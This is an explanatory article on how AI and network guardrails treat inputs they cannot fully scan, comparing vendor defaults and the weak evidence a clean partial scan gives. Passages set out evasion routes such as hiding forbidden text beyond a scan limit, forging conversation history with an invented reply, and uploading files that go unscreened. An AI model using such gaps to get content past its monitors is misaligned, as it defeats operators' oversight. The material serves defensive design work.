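# How content-scanning guardrails should handle inputs they cannot fully scan

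## What is a scanning budget, and what are the choices when it runs out?

A guardrail is a check that inspects content going into or out of a computer system and can stop it. Examples include virus scanners on mail servers and firewalls that examine requests to websites. Work on large language models uses the word more narrowly. For example, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) applies it to software that screens a model's inputs and outputs against content and safety policies. These checks can run at several points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's definitions for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, in which "retrieval rails" apply to passages fetched for the model, "output rails" to the model's answer, and "execution rails" to the inputs and outputs of the tools the model calls.

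The scanner is the part of a guardrail that reads the content and returns a result. It may be a set of rules, a trained classifier, or a language model instructed to judge the content. The protected system is behind the guardrail and acts on the content.

A scanner's scanning budget is the limit on how much of an input it may read or how many resources it may use to scan it. An input that exceeds the budget is an over-limit input. A partial scan occurs when the scanner reads only part of that input, or when only some of the required scanners run. The operator then has to deny the input, send it to a person for review, or allow it. The choice matters because the protected system can often take in far more than its scanner can.

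### An invented example

The examples here all use the same invented document assistant and the same numbers. The assistant answers questions about texts its users upload, and it receives 100,000 requests a day. Its scanner reads only the first 10,000 tokens of each request (a token is the unit in which language models read text, roughly three-quarters of an English word), while the model accepts up to 200,000. Of the daily requests, 98,000 fall within the scanner's limit, and the other 2,000 are contracts of 40,000 tokens each.

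| | Ordinary requests | Contracts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per day | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per request | 2,000 on average | 40,000 | 2,760 on average |
| Tokens per day | 196 million | 80 million | 276 million |
| Tokens scanned | 196 million | 20 million | 216 million |
| Tokens not scanned | 0 | 60 million | 60 million |

A contract might be four times as long as the scanner's limit but fit easily in the model's context window. If the guardrail allows it, the model receives 30,000 unscanned tokens.

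Coverage, the share of content that the scanner read, depends heavily on what is counted, so a coverage figure is nearly useless without its unit. The assistant's operator could truthfully report that the scanner looked at 100% of requests, read 98% of requests in full, or read 78% of tokens. For contracts alone, the scanner read 25% of tokens and no document in full.

### Why scanners have limits

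Firewalls limit how many bytes they scan to save memory and time, since holding a request until the rules have run uses memory on every connection. According to AWS's documentation, its web application firewall, AWS WAF, can inspect the first 8 KB of a request's body for some AWS services. For others, the default is 16 KB, which the customer can raise to 64 KB. The firewall also receives at most 200 of a request's headers. If it allows the request, the application receives all of it, including anything beyond these limits.

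Token limits apply to scanners that are language models or classifiers built on them. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available guard model, most guard models fix their window at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. A window is a fixed-length piece of a long input that the scanner reads separately. An operator can cover a long text by moving the window along it, but this takes many scans. A 40,000-token contract needs 40 windows of 1,024 tokens without overlap, or 78 if each window overlaps the last by half so that nothing important is split between windows.

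Without such a procedure, the scanner reads only the beginning of the input. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a test in which the guardrail had to judge whether an answer was faithful to a source passage. Each input put the passage first and the question and answer last. A limit of 256 tokens cut off the question and answer in over 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens and in every longer input, so the guardrail judged those inputs without the text it was meant to check.

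A second reason for token limits is that scanners get worse as texts get longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 widely used guardrails on inputs of 250 to 32,000 tokens with unsafe passages hidden in them. The share of unsafe inputs that the guardrails caught fell by more than 50% on average as the inputs grew. *LongGuard* attributes the loss to dilution (the unsafe passage becomes a smaller fraction of the whole) rather than to length itself. An operator who raises the limit to 40,000 tokens may therefore get more completed scans but less reliable ones.

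Guardrails limit how long a scan can take because someone is waiting for the response. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks programmers' prompts for passwords and confidential material before a coding assistant receives them. Its scanner is a language model that took a median of 669 milliseconds per prompt and at least about 2.4 seconds on the slowest 5% of prompts. By default, the guardrail times out after 10 seconds.

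An archive can contain other archives, nested many layers deep, and a small archive can unpack into more data than the scanner's disk can hold. A scanner therefore stops at a set nesting depth or unpacked size.

Limits on requests per minute come from shared capacity, such as a hosted scanner that many customers use. The document assistant averages 69 requests a minute over a full day. If all its users work the same eight hours, it averages 208 a minute during those hours, and a quota sized for the daily average would leave most requests waiting or unscanned.

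Where scanning is priced per token, the budget is limited by money. Reading every contract in full would raise the assistant's daily scanning volume from 216 to 276 million tokens, a 28% increase for 2% of the requests. Reviewer hours are the scarcest resource, because people read slowly and can work only so many hours a day.

### What the scan found and what the system does

Two things need separate names here. The scan outcome is what the scanner established about the content, and it takes one of five values:

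- **Match.** The scanner found something it looks for. This stands even if most of the input remains unread.
- **No match after a full scan.** The scanner read everything and found nothing.
- **No match after a partial scan.** It read part and found nothing there.
- **Not scanned.** No scanner read any of the content.
- **Scan failed.** A scanner started and returned no usable result, for instance because it crashed, ran out of time or produced a garbled reply.

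The disposition is what the system then does with the input: deny, review or allow. A policy assigns a disposition to each outcome, so it needs five entries. The shortest possible rule has two: deny on a match, otherwise allow. The typical design error in this field is to use "otherwise" to cover the three outcomes that leave it unknown whether the input is clean, as if they were clean results. Under the two-entry rule, the document assistant would allow every contract whose first quarter looked harmless and log it the same way as a two-page letter.

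Some software in use makes this mistake. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) examined 12 open-source tools that use language models to look for security flaws in code. One treats code as safe unless the model's reply begins with "TRUE". Another turns a reply it cannot parse into an empty list of findings. A third can cap the number of code units it analyses and drop the rest. In each case, the user sees a report without findings, just as they would if the code were sound. Evron helps maintain two of the tools and makes no claim about how common these faults are.

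The same fault can exist without ever being triggered. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, reports that an audit of its own test software found a place where an empty list of runs would have received a default label containing the word "clean". This had never happened, and the software now raises an error instead. The study also counts a database check that exceeds 30 seconds as a failed check.

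Merging outcome with disposition also causes problems when the default is to block, though less dangerous ones. PolicyGuard blocks a prompt after a timeout, an unreadable reply or a service error. Blocking is defensible in these cases, but if only the decision is recorded, a count of blocked prompts would mix leaked passwords with network faults. In the main test, 93 of the scanner's 927 replies were not in the required format. Park and colleagues recovered the decisions with a fallback method, but the rule as they state it would have blocked all 93 prompts, regardless of their content.

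### Why a scan stays incomplete

The input may be too large, as with the contracts. This usually results in a partial scan, or in no scan if the scanner rejects the input outright. The sender has complete control over the input's size, since anyone can make a text longer.

The scanner may be unable to decode a file of any size because it is encrypted, damaged, or in a format the scanner can't parse. Here too, the sender controls whether the file is encrypted, although most people who password-protect a document do so because their employer told them to.

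The scanner may be unavailable because it is down, overloaded, over its quota or too slow. The cause lies mainly with the operator or the scanner's provider, and an outage affects good and bad inputs alike. However, a sender can help cause one by flooding the scanner with work.

Finally, the content may never reach the scanner. The five headers that AWS WAF does not receive are one example, and agents that act through software tools create many more. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and work out which of them pass through the point where a given control sits. A gateway that checks calls to remote tool servers cannot check a file write made directly by a tool inside the agent's own process. By their analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every control placed above the operating system's kernel. They reached most of this by reasoning about designs,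 since their test workload ran only four of the paths.

This last cause is harder to detect than the others because a scanner can log a timeout but not content it never received. Toyoda and colleagues therefore tested their analysis on running systems by comparing each control's records with an independent record of what the kernel had observed. For the few paths they ran, the comparison confirmed the gaps they had derived. The operator decides what passes through the guardrail, but a sender who knows the arrangement can route content around it, in the simplest case by adding headers.

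An unscanned input deserves more suspicion when the sender could have caused it to go unscanned. Inputs missed during an outage are roughly a sample of ordinary traffic, so the operator can assume they are about as likely to be harmful as the rest. That assumption fails when senders can avoid the scan, because people with something to hide have a reason to do so.

### Failing closed and failing open

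When a guardrail cannot complete a check, it fails closed if it blocks the content and fails open if it lets the content through. A guardrail that sends content to human review fails closed temporarily if it holds the content until someone has read it, but fails open if it lets the content through and someone reviews it later.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a design flaw in which a product responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. According to the entry, designers usually do this to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down. Its main example is an exhausted budget. A network switch keeps a table of which device is on which port. When an attacker fills the table, some switches start sending all traffic to every port. An eavesdropper can then read it, and nobody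 notices because the network keeps working.

The entry covers errors and failures, but a partial scan often produces neither. A scanner that reads 10,000 tokens of a contract and returns "no match" has worked as designed. Because the fail-closed setting applies only to timeouts and crashes, an operator may turn it on, assume it covers partial scans, and still allow 2,000 documents a day that were only half or a quarter scanned.

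Most arguments for failing closed go back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. Two of its eight design principles for protecting stored information apply directly to scanning budgets.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so access is denied unless specified conditions are met. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason is that a fault in a mechanism that explicitly grants permission tends to cause a refusal, and the person refused will complain, whereas a fault in one that explicitly excludes tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

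A scanner that looks for bad content works by exclusion. It passes everything except what it recognises, so any token it fails to read makes the input more likely to get through. An operator can reverse this without changing the scanner by admitting input automatically only when a full scan finds no match. Evron extends the principle from access to results, concluding that software should never report a failure as a pass and should keep "not analyzed" separate from "clean".

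Complete mediation, the other principle, requires a check on every access to every object. Content that never reaches the scanner violates it. Whether a partial scan does too depends on what counts as an object. The document assistant checks all 100,000 objects if each request is one, but if the object is the text that the model will read, 60 million tokens a day go unchecked. The second definition is more accurate because the model acts on the text. Saltzer and Schroeder also ask designers to be sceptical of remembered results, which applies to guardrails that store a document's verdict and reuse it after the document or the scanner's rules have changed. They did not regard any of the principles as absolute, and saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to look at the design again.

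Denying access may not always be the safe choice. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, argues that the 1975 reasoning assumes, without saying so, that people want the system in order to use information. Someone who is refused more information still has what they had before, so the refusal does no harm. The argument fails where software controls physical things. Massacci's main case is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to take control back from the anti-stall software, but the software, acting on faulty sensor data, put the aircraft into a dive. Even an ordinary door may need to deny some people and allow others. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which always keeps outsiders out but lets the people inside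 leave in an emergency.

The old assumption that blocking is safe holds for the document assistant. If it refuses a user's contract, the user loses time and doesn't get an answer, but still has the contract. The assumption may not hold for a guardrail on the commands that an agent sends to machinery, because the command it cannot finish checking might be the one that switches the machine off.

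## What do existing guardrails do with inputs they cannot fully scan?

Most guardrail products let the operator choose whether to block or allow an input that the scanner could not finish scanning, and each has a default. The defaults differ even between products that use the same scanner. They can also change between versions, as they did when AISIX, a gateway for language models, and Suricata, a network scanner, went from failing open to failing closed. The makers' manuals describe how a product should behave but not how often it reaches its limits, so a rule that lets unscanned content through might apply to one request in a hundred or one in ten million.

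### When the input is too large

AWS WAF runs each request through a list of rules. A rule has a test, such as whether the body contains database commands, and an action to take if the test succeeds, such as Block, Allow or Count. If no rule settles the matter, the firewall applies a default action that the operator has chosen. Since the firewall receives only the beginning of a long body, each rule that reads bodies also needs an instruction for requests over the limit. As of July 2026, AWS offers three:

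- **Continue.** The rule tests the part within the limit as usual.
- **Match.** The rule treats the request as a match without testing any of it, and the firewall applies the rule's action.
- **No match.** The rule treats the request as not matching, again without testing it, and the firewall moves on to the next rule.

An operator who creates a rule in AWS's web console has to pick one of these. A rule created any other way gets Continue.

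Suppose an attacker sends a request with a 9,000-byte body to two websites, each behind an Application Load Balancer (an AWS service that spreads traffic over several servers), and hides database commands in the last 808 bytes. The firewall receives only the first 8,192 bytes, according to *Body*, AWS's programming reference for this setting, so the commands never reach it. Each site has one firewall rule. The first site, a public shop, blocks any body that contains database commands and allows everything else. The second, a supplier portal, allows any body that contains a valid order number and blocks everything else.

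| Option | Public shop | Supplier portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Allows the request, because the first 8,192 bytes are harmless | Allows the request if the order number is in the first 8,192 bytes; otherwise blocks it |
| Match | Blocks it untested | Allows it untested |
| No match | Allows it untested | Blocks it untested |

Match therefore applies the rule's own action, which is not always to deny. For the supplier portal, the action is to allow. If the action is Count, the firewall notes the match and goes on to the next rule. No match is the strict choice for the portal, but for the shop it is even weaker than Continue, because it would also let through an attack in the first 8,192 bytes. Both Match and No match record an input that the rule did not scan as if the scan had been completed.

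AWS advises operators to block every body larger than the limit and then make exceptions. The operator puts the blocking rule ahead of the others, so it also covers rule groups from other vendors whose handling of long bodies the operator can't edit. The blocking rule needs the Match option, presumably because a size test on only the first 8,192 bytes would never find more than 8,192.

Exceptions for large requests again let the application receive bytes that the firewall has not scanned, but only in the exempted requests. One method is an early rule that allows legitimate large requests outright, so the later rules scan none of the body. Another, which AWS describes in a support article, exempts one upload address from the blocking rule, while the remaining rules still scan the first 8 KB.

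The size rule in AWS's core rule set blocks bodies over 8,192 bytes. Behind CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network, the firewall can scan 16,384 bytes by default, so it could scan the whole 9,000-byte request, but this rule would still block it. The document assistant's contracts would exceed the scanning limit at every setting. As plain text, 40,000 tokens come to about 180,000 bytes, of which the firewall would scan under 5% at the 8 KB limit and just over a third at the 64 KB maximum.

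Google's Model Armor is a hosted service that screens prompts and answers for language models. According to Google Cloud (August 2026), it skips any file or text over 4 MB. Each filter also has a token limit, which is 130,000 for the sensitive-data filter and 10,000 for the filters that look for harmful content, child sexual abuse material and prompt injection (text written to override the model's instructions). Plain English text reaches these token limits well before the size limit, since 4 MB of it is over 900,000 tokens.

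A 40,000-token contract is within the sensitive-data filter's token limit but over the other filters' limits. Model Armor would search the whole contract for card numbers but would not complete its search for prompt injection, so the scan would be partial. When a text is over a filter's limit, the filter still reports any match it finds and otherwise reports that it skipped the text. This suggests that the filter reads some of the text, though Google doesn't specify how much. Customers cannot raise the token limits, but the limits don't apply to text sent in the service's real-time streaming mode.

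Model Armor returns a scan result, and the software that called it decides what to do. That software is often an AI gateway, a program that sits between an organisation's applications and its model providers and can run guardrails on everything that passes through. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* (November 2026) describes a gateway that blocks any document over 4 MB by default. If a software tool's output is too large for Model Armor to scan fully, LiteLLM counts that as a scanner error and withholds the output, also by default.

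TrueFoundry, another gateway, gives a narrower rule for the same scanner. Its *Google Model Armor Guardrail Integration* (July 2026) says the gateway blocks content when Model Armor reports a match, and shows it allowing a request when no filter reports one. The guide doesn't cover text that a filter skips. Read literally, the rule would let an over-limit contract through, although the software may do something else. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* (November 2026) says the gateway splits oversized text for providers with a per-request limit. If it does this for Model Armor, with pieces that fit the 10,000-token limit, four calls would cover a contract and no filter would have to skip anything.

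Answers can also be too large to scan. Language models send long answers piece by piece, and a guardrail that must approve an answer has to hold the pieces back until it has read them. According to the AISIX manual page *Guardrail Behavior* (November 2026), the gateway holds up to 262,144 bytes by default, nearly 60,000 tokens of English. It blocks answers that exceed this limit, but for some types of guardrail the operator can choose to release them instead. The gateway then also skips the final scan, so an answer slightly over the limit can be released without any scan.

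Virus scanners have had the same problem for much longer. ClamAV's *clamd.conf(5)* (August 2026) lists the settings of a widely used open-source antivirus program. By default, ClamAV doesn't scan files over 100 MB. For each input, it reads at most 400 MB, follows archives 17 levels deep, reads up to 10,000 of the files inside and stops after 120 seconds. The 400 MB limit covers both an archive and everything unpacked from it, so a 20 MB archive that unpacks into five 90 MB files exceeds the limit even though each file is small enough to scan.

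By default, ClamAV raises no alert when a file exceeds its limits. An operator can switch on a setting that reports such a file as infected, under a virus name beginning "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded". Like Match in AWS WAF, this setting treats an unscanned input as a detection, so whatever handles infected files will handle it too. The manual lists file size, total size and nesting depth as the limits that trigger the alert. That list omits the number of files and the time limit, so an operator who relies on the alert should test those separately.

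The manual warns that setting the limits too high can severely damage the system, and a file that takes too long to scan can lock up the scanning process. For mail servers, it suggests matching the largest amount of data that a program may send to ClamAV to the largest attachment the server accepts. The server then rejects any attachment too big to submit, though one that expands when unpacked can still exceed the other limits. The document assistant could similarly refuse uploads over 10,000 tokens, but this would exclude every contract.

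### When the scanner is down or too slow

Google's platform for running Gemini models can use Model Armor to screen every prompt and response. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (October 2026), the platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error, or isn't available in the region handling the request. Google acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts and responses.

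Other faults do stop a request. It fails if the region has Model Armor but lacks the customer's template, the saved set of filters specified in the request, whereas it goes through unscreened if the region doesn't have Model Armor at all. When the customer has chosen the mode that blocks violations, the platform also reports errors in permissions and quotas. Google doesn't explain why it treats these faults differently. A plausible reason is that the platform blocks requests when the customer can fix the fault and lets them through when only Google can. The guide offers no setting to block the requests that would otherwise go through unscreened.

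Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, has a similar rule. If its content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering and returns an ordinary success code, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (April 2026). The October 2024 version, *Content filtering*, gives the same rule. Microsoft doesn't state how long the filter has, and neither version describes a way to make the service block the request instead.

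Microsoft advises developers to check each response for an error message showing that the filter didn't run. A developer can fail closed by withholding any answer that carries this message. The model will already have processed the unfiltered prompt, but the user won't have seen the answer. An application that checks only the success code would miss the error.

TrueFoundry still fails open by default, at least with Model Armor. In November 2025, TrueFoundry documented that timeouts and network errors in a guardrail did not block requests. In the newer documentation, operators can choose from three strategies. "Enforce" blocks violations and any request the guardrail failed to check. "Enforce But Ignore On Error", the default for the Model Armor integration, blocks violations but lets a request through when the guardrail fails. "Audit" logs violations but blocks nothing.

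TrueFoundry calls this strategy "the safest default" because an outage at the guardrail's provider won't take the customer's application down. Mend, which publishes a guardrail library, similarly calls its default of continuing after a guardrail fails "fail-safe" and the strict alternative "fail-secure". This use of "fail-safe" is nearly the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by fail-safe defaults in 1975. An operator comparing products should check what happens to the request rather than rely on these labels.

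LiteLLM blocks requests by default when Model Armor returns an error. A Model Armor outage would therefore stop guarded requests that go through LiteLLM, while requests through Google's own integration or a default TrueFoundry setup would continue unscreened.

However, LiteLLM's setting covers both outages and oversized documents, so an operator who relaxes it to keep the service running during outages also admits every document over 4 MB. Those documents deserve more suspicion than requests missed in an outage, because the sender controls their length. LiteLLM has a separate exemption for attachments that are only a link or a file identifier, where the gateway has no content to send to the scanner. With this exemption, LiteLLM still blocks requests when a document is oversized or the scanner returns an error.

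Since version 0.11.0, AISIX has blocked requests by default when a guardrail's scanning service is unreachable. Earlier versions let them through unless the operator configured otherwise. The new default applies to guardrails that operators declare in a configuration file and to those created after the upgrade. Existing guardrails in the paid edition kept their previous setting because that edition had always stored it explicitly.

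Another change to AISIX can loosen a guardrail even if no one changes its settings. Earlier versions ignored the fail-open setting for the built-in keyword and personal data filters, because these run inside the gateway and don't depend on an outside service. Newer versions also apply the setting when the gateway cannot decode the content, so a keyword filter that was already set to "fail open" will let undecodable requests through after an upgrade. *Guardrail Behavior* recommends reviewing these settings before upgrading.

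Suricata, which inspects network traffic for attacks, has different defaults depending on where it sits in the network. It can block traffic if it is placed directly in the traffic's path, but otherwise it only detects attacks and raises alerts. Suricata's *Exception Policies* (June 2026) describes what happens when Suricata runs out of the fixed memory it has for tracking connections and reassembling data, or when its parser fails. In the blocking position, it drops the whole connection by default, or just the packet if it can't drop the connection. Connections that Suricata first sees midway are an exception if the operator has chosen to accept them. In the detecting position, it ignores the condition. An older edition of *Exception Policies* shows that before version 7.0, Suricata ignored these conditions by default in both positions.

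Suricata also offers more choice than the AI gateways. An operator can set one policy for everything or a separate policy for each of six conditions. When Suricata lets traffic through, it can stop looking for attacks but continue to parse and log the connection, or it can stop processing the connection altogether. Strict policies can have side effects. If Suricata drops one packet for lack of memory, it may treat the following packets as a connection it has joined midway, which also triggers the policy for that condition.

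### Content that the settings leave unread

A guardrail may also skip content because a setting or the product's design excludes it, even when the input is short and the scanner is working. A fail-closed setting usually has no effect in these cases, because no check has failed.

Chat applications often resend the whole conversation with every new message, and AISIX scans all of it by default. A password pasted into the first message can therefore keep blocking the conversation, even long after the user has moved on to other topics. Operators can avoid this with the "latest_turn" setting, which limits the scan to whatever follows the model's last reply and leaves out the developer's standing instructions. The gateway still forwards the unscanned history to the model.

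Suppose a user of the document assistant pastes in a contract and asks several questions about it. Under this setting, the guardrail would scan the contract with the first question, as far as its budget allowed, and then scan only the new questions, while the model received all 40,000 tokens every time. Skipping text is reasonable if an earlier scan covered it. But the sender's software supplies the conversation history, and the rule as documented includes no check that the model wrote the replies in it. A sender could apparently put harmful text first, add an invented reply, and end with a harmless question, and the guardrail would scan only that question.

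In TrueFoundry's gateway, a request header sets how much of the conversation the guardrails scan. They scan all of it by default, but the header can limit them to the last message or the last few. TrueFoundry warns that scanning only the last message misses new content when an agent adds several messages at once, such as a tool's results followed by a user's question. The gateway also removes the developer's instructions before it calls any guardrail except one CrowdStrike product. If the document assistant placed uploaded contracts in those instructions, most of the guardrails would not scan them, whatever their length.

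Azure's filter checks text differently depending on how the developer labels it. In October 2024, Microsoft documented that in chat requests the filter checked the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It looked for hidden instructions in documents only if the developer had marked them as documents. The April 2026 documentation still lists this formatting as a requirement, so the filter would presumably not run the document check on a contract pasted in as ordinary text.

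Uploaded files are a larger gap. Model Armor can scan documents when software calls it directly, but according to Google Cloud (August 2026), Gemini Enterprise is the only one of its integrations with other Google services that supports them. In the separate, similarly named Agent Platform integration, Model Armor does not screen PDFs or other uploads. It would scan part of a contract that a user pasted there as text, but none of it if the user uploaded it as a PDF. AISIX runs no guardrails on its file upload and download routes, even if the operator has set every guardrail to fail closed.

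LiteLLM lets images through unscanned under any setting, on the grounds that Model Armor's file interface doesn't accept them. Google, however, lists images among the content that Model Armor's direct interface supports. The two descriptions may refer to different versions, so an operator who needs images scanned would have to test whether Model Armor accepts them.

The AISIX gateway holds back a streamed answer when a blocking guardrail applies to it, whereas the TrueFoundry gateway skips its guardrails on answers whenever the answer is streamed. A developer who turns on streaming in TrueFoundry so that users see text sooner therefore also turns off those checks. Earlier versions of AISIX scanned the reasoning that some models write before answering, though only on some routes and as a side effect. The current version generally doesn't, so a forbidden phrase that appears only in the reasoning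 no longer blocks the response.

Even a correctly configured guardrail can miss traffic if the operator attaches it in the wrong place. AISIX lets operators group several models under one name and send requests to the group. A guardrail attached to one of the models runs when a request names that model directly but not when the request names the group, even if the gateway then picks the same model. Attaching the guardrail to the group as well closes this gap.

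### Where the defaults agree and conflict

These products' documented options are to block an input they can't fully scan, allow it, or allow it and log something. None of the options sends the input to a person, so an operator who wants human review has to build it separately. Most of the products let the operator choose between blocking and allowing, but the documentation for Google's platform integration and Azure OpenAI describes no such choice for outages.

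Existing guardrails have different defaults for oversized content and scanner failures. AWS WAF and ClamAV let the unread part of a large input through unless configured otherwise, while AISIX blocks oversized streamed answers and LiteLLM blocks oversized documents. When the scanner fails, Google's platform, Azure OpenAI and TrueFoundry's Model Armor integration let content through, while AISIX, LiteLLM and Suricata running inline block it.

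Commercial incentives probably explain some of this. Google and Microsoft run the models as well as the filters, so if they failed closed, a fault in a filter would interrupt a service that many customers depend on. A customer who installs a separate gateway to enforce a policy may care more about enforcement. But the pattern is loose. TrueFoundry sells such a gateway and fails open, and AWS WAF is a security product that by default lets long requests through after scanning only part of them.

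These differences matter most when an organisation puts one product in front of another. Suppose it puts AISIX, set to fail closed, in front of Azure OpenAI. If Azure's filter goes down, Azure still returns an answer with a success code. The AISIX setting applies to AISIX's own guardrails, so nothing in its documented rules would block that answer just because Azure had not filtered it.

| Product (date of documentation) | Budget or condition | What happens to the traffic by default | Can the operator change it? |
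| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS WAF (July 2026) | First 8 KB of the body for some services, first 16 KB for others | Rules test the part within the limit; if the firewall allows the request, all of it goes through | Yes, for each rule; some services also permit a limit of up to 64 KB |
| Model Armor, called directly (August 2026) | 4 MB; 10,000 tokens for most filters with a token limit, 130,000 for sensitive data | A filter reports that it skipped the text unless it found a match; the calling software decides | The limits are fixed, but the operator controls the calling software |
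| Model Armor in Google's Agent Platform (October 2026) | Model Armor is unreachable, has an error or is missing from the region | The request continues unscreened | No documented setting |
| Azure OpenAI (April 2026) | The filter is down or exceeds an unstated time limit | The request completes unfiltered | No documented setting; the application can withhold the answer |
| AISIX (November 2026) | 262,144 bytes of streamed answer; scanner failure | Blocked | Yes, although some guardrail types always block oversized answers |
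| LiteLLM with Model Armor (November 2026) | 4 MB per document; scanner failure | Blocked | Yes, with one setting for both |
| TrueFoundry with Model Armor (July 2026) | Scanner failure | The request continues | Yes, by choosing "Enforce" |
| ClamAV (August 2026) | 100 MB per file; 400 MB, 17 levels, 10,000 files and 120 seconds per input | ClamAV leaves the excess unscanned and raises no alert; the calling software decides | Yes: the limits, and an alert for three of them |
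| Suricata (June 2026) | Memory limits; parser errors | Dropped when Suricata is inline; ignored when it only detects | Yes, for each condition |

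## What does a clean result on part of an input prove?

When a scanner has read only part of an input, a match proves much more than a clean result does. If the scanner finds a card number on page 3 of a contract, the contract contains a card number, but finding nothing on page 3 doesn't rule out a card number on page 4. An operator can therefore act on a match without finishing the scan, but has to scan the whole input before calling it clean.

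The exception is when something else can cancel a match. Model Armor lets customers write exclusion rules that excuse certain matches, but it applies them only to the first 130,000 tokens. If a longer input contains a match that no rule has excused within that limit, the filter reports that it skipped the text, according to Google Cloud. Software that allows skipped inputs would then let through text in which the filter had found a match. The same page lists a limit of 65,536 tokens for most Model Armor filters, while the August 2026 documentation lists 10,000, so an operator should check which limit applies.

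### How much a clean partial scan lowers the risk

Suppose the document assistant receives 20,000 contracts and 1% of them, or 200, contain a violation, meaning a passage that the operator's policy forbids. The scanner reads the first quarter of each contract and recognises 90% of the violations it reads. If a violation is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, 50 of the 200 are in that quarter, and the scanner catches 45. The other 155 are among the 19,955 contracts with a clean result, so a contract with a clean result has a 0.78% chance of containing a violation.

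The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let p be the probability of a violation before the scan, f the share of the text that the scanner reads, and d its detection rate, the share of violations it recognises among those it reads. The scanner catches a violation with probability fd and misses it with probability 1 − fd. Clean results come from two groups: contracts with a missed violation, which make up p(1 − fd) of the total, and harmless contracts, which make up 1 − p. Together they come to 1 − pfd. The probability that a violation remains after a clean result is therefore

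p(1 − fd) / (1 − pfd)

With p = 0.01, f = 0.25 and d = 0.9, this is 0.00775 / 0.99775, or 0.78%. With a full scan (f = 1), it would be 0.10%.

When violations are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so a clean result removes about fd of the risk, which here is 22.5%. A better scanner would hardly help, because 150 of the 155 missed violations are in text that it never reads. Even if it recognised every violation it read, a risk of 0.75% would remain. When teams searching for a sunken ship find nothing in one area, they likewise judge the wreck less likely to be there and more likely to be in each of the other areas. If the operator can run a second scan, that scan should start with the unread text.

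The formula assumes that the scanner raises no false alarms, but this makes little difference. If the scanner also flagged 5% of the first quarters that contained no violation, the remaining risk would still round to 0.78%.

The assumption about position matters far more. f is the probability that the violation is in the part the scanner reads, which equals the share of tokens read only if the position is random. A sender who knows that the scanner stops after 10,000 tokens can put the forbidden passage after that point. If all senders of harmful contracts do this, f is zero and the risk after a clean result is still p, or 1%, so the result proves nothing. If only half of them do it, the risk falls to 0.89%.

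An operator can't detect this avoidance from the scanner's own counts. Under the original assumptions, an operator who sees 45 matches in 20,000 contracts can divide by 0.225 and correctly estimate 200 violations. If every sender kept violations out of the first quarter, the scanner would find no matches, and the same calculation would give an estimate of zero. To tell avoidance from good behaviour, the operator has to scan some contracts in full, or at least in other places, and compare the match rates.

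### Choosing which part to read

The simplest method is truncation, which means reading only the beginning of an input. Model Armor does this with links, checking only the first 256 in a text. Truncation can work well when the harmful content runs through the whole input.

The guardrail tested in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, for example, judges a prompt by its similarity to 100 stored examples, half of them allowed and half forbidden. One component compares them using the internal state of a language model that has read the whole prompt. The other uses a small text encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

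On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the component that read only the beginning scored 0.81 and 0.76 in two versions of the test, while the component that read everything scored 0.59 and 0.52. The harmful topic was present throughout these prompts, and it was about as easy to detect from the first 256 tokens as from the middle or last 256. The full-text component scored low largely because its stored examples were all short. With longer examples and scores taken at regular intervals through the text, its average rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

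A contract with one forbidden clause is a harder case. The scanner could read the same number of tokens but choose them at random. Suppose it divides the 40,000 tokens into 40 windows of 1,000 and reads ten. If the violation fits in one window, the scanner fails to read it 75% of the time, just as it would by reading the first ten. But senders can't know which windows it will read, so the 0.78% figure holds even if they know the method. The chance of at least one match also grows with repeated attempts. It reaches 92% after ten contracts, each with a one-window violation, if the scanner detects 90% of the violations it reads.

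Scanning random windows works much better than truncation when a violation is visible in several places. Suppose the scanner reads 10 of 40 windows at random, and any of four windows would reveal the violation. The chance that the first of the four is unread is 30/40. If it is, the chance that the second is also unread is 29/39, and so on. The probability that the scanner reads none of the four is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%.

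Spacing the scanned windows evenly can improve on this. If the four windows containing the violation are adjacent, a scanner that reads every fourth window from a random starting point always reads one of them, while a scanner that reads the first ten misses all four 73% of the time. But no choice of ten windows helps with a violation that occupies only one, because three-quarters of the text is still unread.

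### How detection changes with length

The formula uses a fixed detection rate, but guardrails tend to miss more in longer texts. Chen and colleagues measured this by placing short texts labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 public test sets, in Wikipedia text that some of the guardrails under test had already judged harmless. They used five positions and total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words.

On average, the guardrails caught 76% of the unsafe texts at the shortest length and 25% at the longest, while their accuracy on safe texts changed by only about one percentage point. A long input with an unsafe passage was therefore likely to get the same result as a harmless one.

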